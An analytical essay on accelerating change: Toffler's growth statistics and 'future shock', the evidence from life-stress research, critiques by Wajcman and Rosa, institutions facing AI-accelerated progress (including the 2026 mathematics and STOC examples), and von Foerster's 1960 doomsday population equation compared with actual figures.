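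Suppose the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and a career lasts 45 years. The total has then doubled three times in the past 45 years, so it started that period at one-eighth of its current size. Everyone in that eighth has retired, and the other seven-eighths, or 87.5%, are still working. In general, the share still working is 1 − 2^(−L/T), where L is the length of a career and T is the doubling time. This share doesn't depend on the year. As The New York Review of Books observed, ever since the steady doubling began, most of the scientists who had ever lived had been recent ones.

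If the same number of people had become scientists every year from 1665 to 1963, only about 15% of all scientists would have been at work in 1963. A share near 87% therefore rules out linear growth, but it doesn't show that the growth rate was rising. If the growth rate had been rising, the share would have risen too. For example, a fall in the doubling time from 50 years to 15 would eventually raise the share from 46% to 87.5%. Gastfriend estimated that 90% of all scientists who had ever lived were alive in the early 2010s, assuming that scientists finish a PhD at 27 and die at 80, so the share had hardly changed in fifty years.

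The economist Kenneth Boulding made a similar claim, which Toffler called one of the most striking statements of the break with the past. Boulding said that, by many statistical measures, the date that divides human history into two equal halves was within living memory. He placed the midpoint at about the time of his own birth and said that almost as much had happened since he was born as before.

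When a running total grows at a steady exponential rate, its midpoint, the date by which half of it had accumulated, is always one doubling time ago. If the total doubles every 15 years, half of it dates from the last 15 years, whether the person counting lives in 1770 or 1970. Boulding was born in 1910 and was writing in the 1960s, so his midpoint implies a doubling time of about 55 years, or growth of roughly 1.3% a year. At that steady rate, anyone in middle age could place the midpoint near their own birth.

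Some of Toffler's other figures also describe a nearly constant growth rate. He reported that four cities had at least a million people in 1850, nineteen in 1900 and 141 in 1960. The number of such cities therefore grew by 3.2% a year in the first period and 3.4% a year in the second.

Toffler's energy figures are better evidence for a rising rate. They came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who used the letter Q for the energy in about 33 billion tons of coal. From the time of Christ to the mid-nineteenth century, people used an average of less than half a Q per century. The rate was one Q per century by 1850 and about ten in Bhabha's own day. A tenfold rise in a century is growth of 2.3% a year. As with Adams's coal, growth must have been much slower in earlier centuries. Toffler also concluded that people had used half of the energy of the past 2,000 years in the last hundred, but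 Bhabha's figures don't show this. A smooth rise from one Q per century to ten adds up to about four Q over the century, while people could have used as much as nine in the earlier centuries.

### Toffler's cycle of innovation

Toffler described innovation as a cycle. Someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the result spreads through society, which gives people further ideas. He thought the cycle was speeding up because each turn left more machines to work with, and because society had learned to get through each stage faster. Companies and governments now ran a research and development industry to shorten the delays.

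Toffler's account of how one machine leads to another resembles Ogburn's. A new machine changes existing ones by allowing people to combine them in new ways. His example was the computer, which engineers had joined to sensors, communications equipment and power sources to make what he called a single "super-machine" for exploring space. The parts seldom fit together as they are, so engineers have to adapt them, which requires more inventions.

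Toffler wrote that the number of possible combinations rises exponentially as the number of machines rises arithmetically. This is correct if a combination can include any number of machines. Ten machines allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty allow more than a million. If machines are only joined in pairs, ten allow 45 combinations and twenty allow 190.

He also thought machines changed how people think. Clocks came before the Newtonian picture of the universe as a great clockwork, and computers had already led biologists and psychologists to new theories of how people learn, remember and decide. A machine could thus inspire ideas in fields unrelated to its original purpose. This part of his account is the hardest to measure, and he gave no figures for it.

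Toffler argued that knowledge drives technological change, and he counted books to show that knowledge was growing. Before 1500 Europe produced at most 1,000 titles a year. By 1950 it produced 120,000 a year, and by 1960 it could match a century of medieval output in seven and a half months, which works out at 160,000 a year. The doubling time was about 65 years over the first 450 years and about 24 years in the 1950s, so this series does show a rising growth rate. Toffler conceded that not every book adds to knowledge, but he thought the number of titles roughly followed the pace of discovery.

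His example of discovery was the chemical elements. People knew eleven before Gutenberg, scientists found some seventy more over the next 450 years, and since 1900 they had been adding one every three years. Discovery had actually slowed since the nineteenth century, when chemists identified about fifty elements, or one every two years, but his comparison obscures this. Nature has a limited number of elements, and once chemists had found most of them, more knowledge and better instruments could not keep up the rate.

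### Were the delays getting shorter?

To support the claim that ideas were reaching practical use sooner, Toffler first gave examples of long delays in the past. Engineers found a use for conic sections 2,000 years after Apollonius described them, and typewriters went on sale a century and a half after the first English patent for one. A list of slow cases cannot show that long delays were typical, and there were also fast cases, such as doctors' use of X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895.

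Toffler also cited a study by Frank Lynn of twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics, integrated circuits and synthetic leather. Lynn found that the average time from a scientific discovery to a useful technology had fallen by more than 60% since the beginning of the twentieth century. On how quickly products then spread, Toffler cited Robert B. Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time from an electrical appliance's first sale to its peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, the electric range and the refrigerator, and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as the electric frying pan, television and the combined washer-dryer.

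Young's comparison makes the later appliances seem to have spread faster than they did. *Future Shock* came out in 1970, so an appliance that went on sale in 1959 could show a delay of at most eleven years, and one from 1939 at most 31. None of the later appliances could have matched the earlier average of 34 years, however slowly it was spreading. An appliance that was still spreading would either have been left out of the sample or have had a temporary high counted as its peak. Lynn's figures have the same problem, because a recent discovery could enter his sample only if someone had already found a use for it.

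The earlier appliances also spread slowly because most American homes had no electricity in 1920, and the Depression and a world war then held back sales. By the 1950s nearly every home had electricity, which explains some of the fall from 34 years to eight. That partly supports Toffler, since one technology had made it easier for others to spread, but electrification could provide this boost only once.

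Broader data confirm that delays have shortened. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived sooner. Their figure is not directly comparable with Young's 34 or eight years, because they measured the time from invention to a technology's arrival in a country, whereas Young measured the time from a product's first sale to its peak output in one rich country. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

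Generative AI has spread faster than Young's appliances did. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and colleagues found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The personal computer had reached about 20% three years after its mass-market launch, and the internet about 30%. Much of the difference arose because early computers cost thousands of dollars, while most people could open a chatbot on a phone they already owned. The delay would also be longer if measured from invention, because researchers had been building language models for years before ChatGPT.

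### The record of travel speeds

Toffler's most dramatic series was the top speed at which people could travel. The last column of the table gives the average doubling time since the previous entry. Toffler dated the final speed only to the 1960s, so the table uses 1961, when people first went into orbit.

| Date | Fastest travel | Miles per hour | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6000 BCE | Camel caravan | 8 | – |
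| 1600 BCE | Chariot | 20 | 3,300 |
| 1880s | Steam locomotive | 100 | 1,500 |
| 1938 | Aircraft | 400 | 29 |
| 1958 | Aircraft | 800 | 20 |
| 1961 | Space capsule | 18,000 | less than 1 |

Unlike the share of scientists alive, these figures show a steeply rising growth rate. But the series mixes average speeds over long distances with top speeds over short ones, and a galloping horse could outrun the chariot. The last entry reflects the effect of gravity more than steady improvement in vehicles. A capsule in low orbit has to travel at about 17,500 miles per hour or it falls back to earth, so the first person in orbit was bound to break the record by a huge margin.

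The trend also ended just as Toffler was writing. Astronauts returning from the moon in 1969 reached nearly 25,000 miles per hour. If the record had kept doubling every twenty years, it would now be around 180,000, but no crew has come close to that. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Each kind of vehicle approached a maximum speed, and the record rose only while a faster kind was available to replace it.

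### Whether more combinations mean faster progress

Ogburn and Toffler both assumed that more possible combinations would lead to more inventions. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, also treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties plant breeders get by crossing existing ones. But in his model, the supply of possible ideas soon becomes so large that it no longer limits growth, which then depends on people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

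For example, if a recipe can include or omit each of 20 ingredients, there are about a million possible recipes. A laboratory that tests 1,000 a year would need about a thousand years to test them all. With ten more ingredients, there are about a billion recipes, and at the same rate the work would take about a million years. The laboratory can speed up only by hiring more people, testing faster or getting better at choosing what to test.

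Most combinations are also worthless. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recalls that when the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations, his colleague George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones's model gives each recipe a random productivity, and people use only the best one found so far. After K tests, the chance that the next recipe beats the record is about 1 in K. For many ordinary distributions, including the normal curve, very good recipes are so rare that the record rises slowly. With an exponential distribution, for example, going from a thousand tests to a million only about doubles the best result. Under that distribution, if the number of tests grew by a constant percentage each year, productivity would rise by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall toward zero.

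Jones shows that combinations can sustain growth if researchers evaluate all the recipes that a growing list of ingredients allows. In this model, the number of recipes evaluated explodes, but productivity grows only at a steady exponential rate, the same percentage rate as the list of ingredients. Evaluating every recipe is a demanding task, because thirty ingredients already allow about a billion. Researchers could do it only by ruling out whole classes of recipes at once, as a cook rejects chicken ice cream without making any.

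Patent data support part of Ogburn's theory, that the stock of technologies accumulates and inventors draw on it. According to research that Jones cites, the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

Ogburn's list of simultaneous discoveries suggests that at any time only a few next steps look worth trying, and that many people can see them. If inventors chose at random among billions of equally promising combinations, two of them would almost never arrive at the same one in the same year. When there are few good options, extra inventors may mostly repeat one another's work, and further progress depends on a discovery that opens new possibilities. When good options are plentiful, the pace depends on how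 many people can test them and how quickly. Toffler believed that the computer had been increasing this capacity for testing since about 1950, but he did not estimate by how much.

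## Toffler's acceleration as a force on people and institutions

Toffler explained in one chapter of *Future Shock* how innovation leads to more innovation. Most of the book is about how the resulting speed of change affects people. He called the acceleration of change "a concrete force that reaches deep into our personal lives" and warned that it could make people ill. This claim is harder to test than his figures for cities or travel speeds, because it requires separating the effect of the rate of change from the effects of the changes themselves.

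### From the 1965 article to the book

The idea came out of the several years Toffler spent reporting on Congress. In a 1994 New Scientist interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *Change Was Going To Accelerate And The Speed Of Change Could Induce*, he recalled that the contraceptive pill, universal television and commercial jet travel had all arrived in the United States between 1955 and 1960, but that politicians spent 99% of their effort running systems that earlier politicians had set up.

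In 1965 Alvin Toffler published "The Future as a Way of Life" in Horizon magazine. He used the term "future shock" for the disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where "yes" may mean "no" and a fixed price is negotiable. Unlike the traveller, a person whose own society has become unfamiliar cannot go home. Toffler wrote that he had coined the term in this article, but Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* reports that the American educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman had used it in 1963.

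In the article, Toffler asked readers to imagine a whole society, including "its weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", moved suddenly into a new world. The passage appears in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016). In the book, he changed "traditional" to "irrational". By 1970 he considered future shock a sickness that many people already had, though he conceded that no medical index listed it.

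### What kind of force?

When Toffler called acceleration a force, he was making several claims, any of which could be true without the others. He thought change had become too fast for the institutions of industrial society to contain. He also thought faster change in the world speeds up a person's experience and upsets their inner balance. Finally, he thought the speed of change has effects of its own, whatever the direction of the change, so a run of welcome changes could harm someone as a run of bad ones would.

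Toffler treated acceleration as a cause, whereas in physics it is the effect of a force. He defined the rate of change as the number of events in a fixed interval, and a count of events can't cause those events. But the rate can still matter when something can respond only at a limited pace. A diver who comes up slowly from thirty metres is usually unharmed, but the same ascent in one minute can cause decompression sickness, because the body needs time to get rid of dissolved nitrogen. Toffler's theory makes most sense in these terms, since he wrote that future shock grows out of the lag between the pace of change in the environment and the limited pace of human response.

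Toffler described life as a series of situations, each made up of things, places, people, organisations and ideas, and each lasting a certain time. When society changes faster, situations get shorter and more of them fit into a year. People have to switch their attention more often, play more roles and make more decisions. More of the situations are also new to them, so past experience helps less.

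Situations are hard to count, so Toffler proposed measuring how long people's relationships with the five components last. He called the rate at which these relationships end and are replaced "transience". Someone who keeps the same house, employer and friends for decades has low transience. He thought two or three percent of the world's people already lived highly transient lives, in places such as New York, London and Tokyo, and that some of them enjoyed it. He cited a study of 517 British scientists and engineers who had moved to North America partly because they liked the faster pace.

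The adaptive range is the band of stimulation within which a person can cope. Below it, as at isolated Antarctic stations, people perform badly because too little happens. Above it, they suffer future shock and their decisions become erratic. Toffler admitted he had less direct evidence for the upper limit. One of his main examples was a British soldier in Burma who fell asleep under machine-gun fire. Investigators attributed this to overpowering apathy as well as tiredness, but the soldier had also been in constant danger of death, so his collapse is weak evidence for the effects of novelty alone.

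To show how unusual the present was, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent 650 of these in caves. Only the last 70 had writing, only the last six had printed words that reached large numbers of people, and only the last two had electric motors. Most of the goods in daily use were developed in the 800th lifetime. This list has the usual weakness of milestone lists, and it also counts lifetimes in sequence, although many people are alive at once. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, only about 9 billion of them before 8000 BCE. By that count, cave-dwellers and their contemporaries lived about 8% of all human lives, but they account for 81% of the lifetimes in Toffler's sequence.

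### The medical evidence

Toffler's biological argument begins with the orientation response, the body's reaction to anything unexpected. The pupils widen, the muscles tense, and a little adrenaline releases stored energy. If the pressure continues, the pituitary gland releases a hormone that makes the adrenal glands produce corticosteroids, which raise blood pressure and turn fat and protein into energy. Toffler believed repeating these reactions too often wears the body out.

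Toffler thought pleasant changes had the same effect, and cited experiments by the Swedish stress researcher Lennart Levi. Levi showed a group of office workers a different film on each of four nights and measured their stress hormones. The hormones fell during a bland travelogue and rose during a war drama, a thriller and a comedy. This is good evidence that enjoyable excitement sets off the stress reaction, but not that it harms health.

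To link change to illness, Toffler relied on a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. *The social readjustment rating scale* (Wallace, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes how they built it. Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each of a list of life events would require, with marriage set at 500, and then divided the average ratings by ten. The death of a spouse scored 100 points, moving house 20 and a vacation 13. A person's score is the sum of the points for the listed events they experienced in a given period, usually a year. Rahe found that people who scored about 150 tended to stay healthy over the following year, while those who fell ill had typically scored over 300.

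Holmes and Rahe told the raters to ignore whether an event was desirable. They therefore built into the scale what Toffler wanted to show, that the amount of change matters and not its desirability.

In August 1967 Rahe and Ransom Arthur, who headed a US Navy psychiatric research unit, tested the scale on about 3,000 men on three cruisers preparing to leave San Diego. The men filled out questionnaires about changes in their lives over the previous year, and about six months later researchers went through the ships' medical records. This design avoided a weakness of earlier studies, in which people who were already ill had to recall what came before. Toffler reported that the tenth of the men with the most life change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least.

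Rahe, Jack Mahan and Arthur published results for about 2,500 of the men in 1970, and the correlation between life change and illness was only 0.118. Life change therefore accounted for 1.4% of the variation in illness (0.118 squared). The earlier figure can also be right. It suggests a stronger effect because it compares only the top and bottom tenths and leaves out the 80% of men in between. A Navy doctor could use the scores to forecast roughly how much illness a whole ship would have, but they would be almost useless for forecasting which sailors would get ill.

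Other studies found somewhat stronger relationships. Johnson and Sarason (1978), in *Recent Developments in Research on Life Stress*, put the usual correlation at 0.20 to 0.30, which still accounts for less than 10% of the variation. They also reported an estimate that 29 of the 42 events on the original questionnaire could be symptoms or results of illness. For example, someone who is sleeping badly and quarrelling with the boss may already be unwell. The relationship remained when researchers counted only events outside a person's control, but a third factor, such as poverty, could still cause both upheaval and illness.

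The most damaging criticism for Toffler was that only bad events may cause stress. Johnson and Sarason cited work by Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer, who scored good and bad events separately and found that only undesirable changes were associated with depression, tension and suicidal feelings. If that is right, a promotion doesn't add to the stress of a dismissal. But Wallace and colleagues describe a later study in which the full list of events predicted stress symptoms better than the undesirable events alone. In the same study, events from the past twelve months predicted symptoms better than events from a whole lifetime. This gives Toffler some support, because it suggests that people recover if changes are far enough apart.

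The Navy researchers themselves became more cautious. In *Life Change and Illness Studies*, Rahe and Arthur (1976) wrote that early work had led to "simplistic" explanations. About 30% of people with very high scores in the first Seattle studies did not fall ill in the following year. Rahe and Arthur now thought that an event's effect depended on how people saw it, how they coped and whether they had others to turn to. In *Behavioral Influences on Immune Function*, Kiecolt-Glaser and Glaser were unimpressed by the objective evidence that stressful events cause organic disease.

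Even a much stronger correlation would have left a gap in the argument, because nobody had shown that technological change makes events such as bereavement, marriage, pregnancy and trouble with in-laws more frequent. Some have become rarer. The death of a close relative scores 63 points, and in most societies before the nineteenth century nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Many families in slow-changing societies would therefore have scored higher on this scale than Toffler's readers.

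### Did life become more transient?

Toffler expected people to change homes and partners more and more often. In the 1960s about one American in five moved house each year, according to the US Census Bureau, but by the early 2020s fewer than one in ten did. The US divorce rate rose as he expected, from 3.5 per thousand people in 1970 to 5.3 in 1981, but then fell to 2.4 by 2022.

His economic forecast also extended a temporary trend. Rich countries' output was growing by 4.5 to 5% a year in the 1960s, so it doubled about every fifteen years, and he thought the doubling times were shrinking. With five doublings in a seventy-year life, output would be 32 times as large in a person's old age as in their infancy. Since the early 1970s, growth in those countries has averaged roughly 2.5% a year, which multiplies output by less than six in seventy years. Toffler also quoted an estimate that the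 world's urban population would double in eleven years, but it took about 27 years according to United Nations figures.

The evidence on attention supports Toffler better. The psychologist Gloria Mark found that in 2004 office workers spent an average of two and a half minutes on one screen before switching, and by the late 2010s about 47 seconds. Some of the fall may come from a change of method, because observers with stopwatches made the early measurements and software made the later ones. Still, the fall fits his picture of people switching between a larger number of shorter situations.

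Most people have coped with the pace of change. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a professional futurist concluded that people had proved more adaptable than Toffler forecast, though one could make a case for his view. Gioia argues that the opposite of future shock happened. Toffler had hedged his forecasts by telling readers to put "probably" before every "will" in the book, and he thought a theory could be useful without being right. But if people adapt to whatever pace they grow up with, the upper limit of their adaptive range isn't fixed, and his theory is much less able to predict a breakdown.

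### The objection from human choice

Toffler compared change to a fire storm, an avalanche, a hurricane and a "roaring current". An essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, republished by Resilience, traces this style to his skills as a journalist. Unlike a hurricane, however, the change he described comes from people's decisions, as when companies launch products, governments pay for space programmes and managers set deadlines. Calling the total a force makes many decisions look like one impersonal cause, and leaves people who might have objected to a particular decision to adapt to it instead. The language of storms is also an odd choice for the period, since Slaughter (2001) places *Future Shock* at a time when many people had begun to see the future as a result of what they did or failed to do.

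Critics call the underlying view technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The sociologist Judy Wajcman has argued against it for decades, and her book *Pressed for Time* (2015) rejects the idea that digital devices make life hectic by themselves. Email can deliver a message in a second, but employers and colleagues decide how soon they expect an answer. Laws can also change that expectation. Since 2017, French companies with at least fifty employees have had to negotiate over workers' right to ignore messages outside working hours.

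Time-use surveys support Wajcman. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), found that American men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women roughly four to eight. Yet many people said they felt more rushed. Wajcman argued that averages hide who is short of time. Households where both parents work have less time to share, and irregular hours make it harder for family and friends to coordinate. These pressures come from jobs and family arrangements as much as from machines.

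One of Toffler's stories fits her argument better than his. Before the Second World War, German engineers helping to build a railway in Iran dismissed local crews for arriving ten minutes late. Iranian engineers eventually persuaded them that, by local standards, the men were remarkably punctual. Toffler presented this as a clash between two cultures' senses of time. But the dismissals came from a rule that the German engineers had made and their Iranian colleagues disputed, not from any requirement of the railway itself.

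Toffler wrote that technology is not the only source of change, and he mentioned climate, atmospheric chemistry and fertility as others. This answers the charge that he explained everything by machines. It is a weaker reply to Wajcman, who found people's decisions missing from his account, because changes in climate or the atmosphere are also impersonal causes.

A better defence is that many separate decisions can add up to something no individual controls. Inflation consists of shopkeepers and firms raising prices, but a single shopper can't reduce it. In the same way, a firm that develops products slowly may lose customers to a faster one, so every firm hurries even if all of them would prefer a gentler pace. Each participant then experiences acceleration as a force, although together they could agree to slow down.

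### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005 and in English in 2013, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguished three kinds of acceleration that Toffler tended to treat as one. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means that knowledge and expectations go out of date sooner. For example, a son in an early modern family might expect to follow his grandfather's trade. Later, people chose their own trade and kept it for life, and now many change occupation more than once. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people do or experience more in a given time.

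Faster technology often doesn't slow the pace of life, even though it saves time on each task. Rosa's explanation is that the amount of activity can grow faster than the speed. Suppose a letter takes twelve minutes to write and an email takes four. Ten letters a day take two hours, and ten emails take only 40 minutes. But thirty emails take two hours again, and sixty take four. Email is three times as fast in every case, so whether the writer gains or loses time depends on how many messages people expect.

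Rosa thought the three kinds of acceleration drive one another. People who are short of time want faster machines, new machines change how people work and live, and keeping up with those changes takes more time. He also described outside pressures on this cycle, including economic competition. He could therefore explain why acceleration can feel like a force without treating technology as its only cause.

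Toffler was particularly concerned about democracy. Citizens and legislators need time to discuss a question, and they need more time when they disagree about values or when the consequences are harder to foresee. If markets and technologies speed up while deliberation does not, politics falls behind what it is supposed to govern.

### Cultural lag and Toffler's remedies

William Ogburn had described this kind of mismatch in 1922 as "cultural lag," the delay between a change in one part of a culture and the adjustment of another part that depends on it. His best-known example was industrial accidents. Machinery had made them a serious problem in the United States by about 1870, but an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. States began to pass effective compensation laws only around 1910. Technology changed first in this case, but Ogburn wrote in 1957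 that a change in ideas or politics could also come first.

Toffler extended Ogburn's idea of lag from institutions to people. Ogburn had described a lag between sectors of society, and Toffler attributed future shock to a lag between society and the human capacity to respond. Adams, too, had thought that acceleration would require a "new social mind".

If institutions lag behind technology by a fixed number of years, steady exponential growth keeps them behind by the same factor. Suppose a technology's power doubles every 35 years and laws always run 35 years behind. The laws then suit a technology half as powerful as the current one, and a century later they will still be behind by a factor of two. But if the doubling time falls to three and a half years while the lag stays the same, the laws are ten doublings behind, a factor of about a thousand. The worry that institutions are falling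 further behind therefore depends on the growth rate rising or the institutions getting slower.

Toffler proposed ways both to help people cope with change and to control it. He suggested that individuals keep "stability zones", such as old friends and habits, while changing jobs, and that society protect communities where life moves slowly. He also wanted a technology ombudsman to investigate complaints about harmful uses of technology, and some way of screening innovations before they spread. His "anticipatory democracy" would have brought citizens together to debate long-term goals. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which could advise but not forbid anything. Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

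Toffler thought people had a finite capacity for change and expected a "massive adaptational breakdown" if they failed to control its pace, so he did not forecast unlimited progress. He believed technology had given people more freedom than any earlier society had, and he did not want to stop it. He hoped to hasten the "controlled—selective—arrival of tomorrow's technologies". This hope is hard to reconcile with his description of acceleration as an elemental force, because people can select technologies only if they have a choice about them.

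### Institutions in a compressed century

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave the worry its current form in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They asked readers to imagine a century of scientific and technological progress compressed into a decade while people think and institutions work at their usual speed. They believe AI could bring this about, but their point about institutions would apply whatever the cause.

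Six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first atomic explosion in July 1945. If technology advanced ten times faster, the same work would take eight months. Ireland proposed an agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and governments signed a treaty in 1968. If negotiations still took ten years, technology would make a century's worth of progress at the old rate before a treaty was signed.

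Institutions might move faster than they used to, because officials can use AI to draft rules, summarise evidence and test proposals. But some delays are useful. A consultation gives people time to find out that a rule affects them, and an election campaign gives voters time to compare candidates, so shortening either would partly defeat its purpose.

Mathematicians faced a sudden change of this kind in 2026. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey captured little of the reaction to the release.

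Toffler used the term "durational expectancies" for people's learned sense of how long things last, and he thought acceleration hurt most when those expectations stayed fixed. A doctorate often takes five years or more, and students had chosen theirs expecting the profession to look much the same at the end. But lowering one's estimate of a career may be good judgement rather than a sign of disorientation. Many students also found the change unwelcome, so, as with the life-change scale, it is hard to tell how much of the distress came from the speed of the change and how much from its direction.

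STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. By November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions and their authors' names public, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

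By Rosa's arithmetic, if the number of papers doubles, AI must halve the time reviewers spend on each one to keep their workload the same. With any smaller speedup, their workload grows even though they work faster. The video partly slows submissions, since an author has to spend time learning the argument well enough to explain it. The committee could introduce it for a single edition and drop it if it fails. Universities have less room to experiment, because they admit doctoral students for years at a time and may employ a professor for thirty years.

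## Growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date

Most of the series that Price and Toffler collected grew exponentially, and exponential growth remains finite at every date. In November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published an equation in *Science* for growth that reaches infinity on a specific day. The Austrian-born physicist Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had studied two thousand years of world population. Their paper, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", was named after the day on which the equation gave an infinite number of people.

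### The 1960 equation

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. In a bottle of fruit flies, each new fly leaves less food for the rest, so the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot accepted this for creatures that can only compete, but argued that people can communicate and form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would be a stronger player, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

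In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population N. If the rate is k × N, the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = kN².

Dividing both sides by N² gives (1/N²) × dN/dt = k. The left side is the speed at which 1/N falls, so 1/N falls by the same amount, k, every year. If the population is N₀ in year t₀, then

1/N = 1/N₀ − k(t − t₀).

Because 1/N starts at 1/N₀ and falls by k every year, it reaches zero after 1/(kN₀) years, and N becomes infinite. If T is the year when this happens, the solution is N = 1/(k(T − t)).

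The astronomer von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, used figures for 1972 to calculate T, the date at which the population would become infinite. The population N₀ was 3.73 billion, and he read k from a graph as 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year, which makes the growth rate kN₀ about 1.9% a year. The time remaining, 1/(kN₀), is then 54 years, so T is 2026. He also plotted 1/N for the previous three centuries and got a nearly straight line, with no sign of a bend up to 1970.

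Under this kind of growth, the population would soon reach even a very high limit. Von Hoerner calculated that if farmers irrigated all the land on earth and planted it with wheat, they could feed about 180 billion people, 48 times the population of 1972. On the curve, the population would reach that number in 2025, one year before it became infinite.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did not assume that the growth rate was exactly proportional to population. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and let the data determine the exponent. The best fit was

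N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The fitted exponent was 0.99, with an error of 0.009, close to the value of exactly 1 that would give the simple equation above. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The error on the date was 5.5 years either way, which put doomsday between 2021 and 2032.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available to each. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had an estimate of world population. The early figures are modern reconstructions, so the calculation tests whether the curve fits those reconstructions, not whether a medieval forecaster would have predicted the date correctly.

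### The joke and the argument

Von Foerster and his colleagues chose the exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, as a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Even without its 5.5-year error, the calculated date of 2026.87 was too imprecise to identify a single day, because a hundredth of a year is almost four days. The researchers also ran the curve backwards, for fun, and found that a solitary Adam would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

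Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem, that no population can keep growing at an ever faster rate. He and his colleagues thought followers of Malthus were wrong to worry about famine, because technology had fed people for a hundred generations and would probably feed at least three more. Their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children for the average family. They mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one method.

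The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its larger point was to warn that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The proposal for a peoplo-stat supports this reading, but the paper's confidence about food does not, because it rests entirely on extending past trends.

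Critics wrote to *Science* in March 1961, and the demographer Ansley Coale joined them in June. Von Foerster and his colleagues answered both times. Much of the dispute was about method. Demographers project a population from its birth and death rates, but the equation contained neither. Von Foerster's group thought the usual methods left out people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating.

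The demographers were right that birth rates are a problem for the formula. A birth rate of 50 per thousand is about as high as large countries have recorded, and at that rate a population cannot grow by more than 5% a year even if nobody dies. The growth rate in the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, so it passes 5% in early 2007. After that, the formula gives growth rates that human populations can't reach, however much food and space they have.

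### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, both for the start of the year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula predicted population well, and its errors were underestimates. In 2010 the mathematician Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but that later data no longer fitted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

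The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. According to David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gave only 1.7% for 1968, so population was growing faster than predicted. Then the actual rate fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed around 1975. By then the population was more than 10% above the curve, which took another twenty years to catch up. Judged by total population alone, the equation would have seemed to work long after its main assumption, that a larger population grows faster, had failed.

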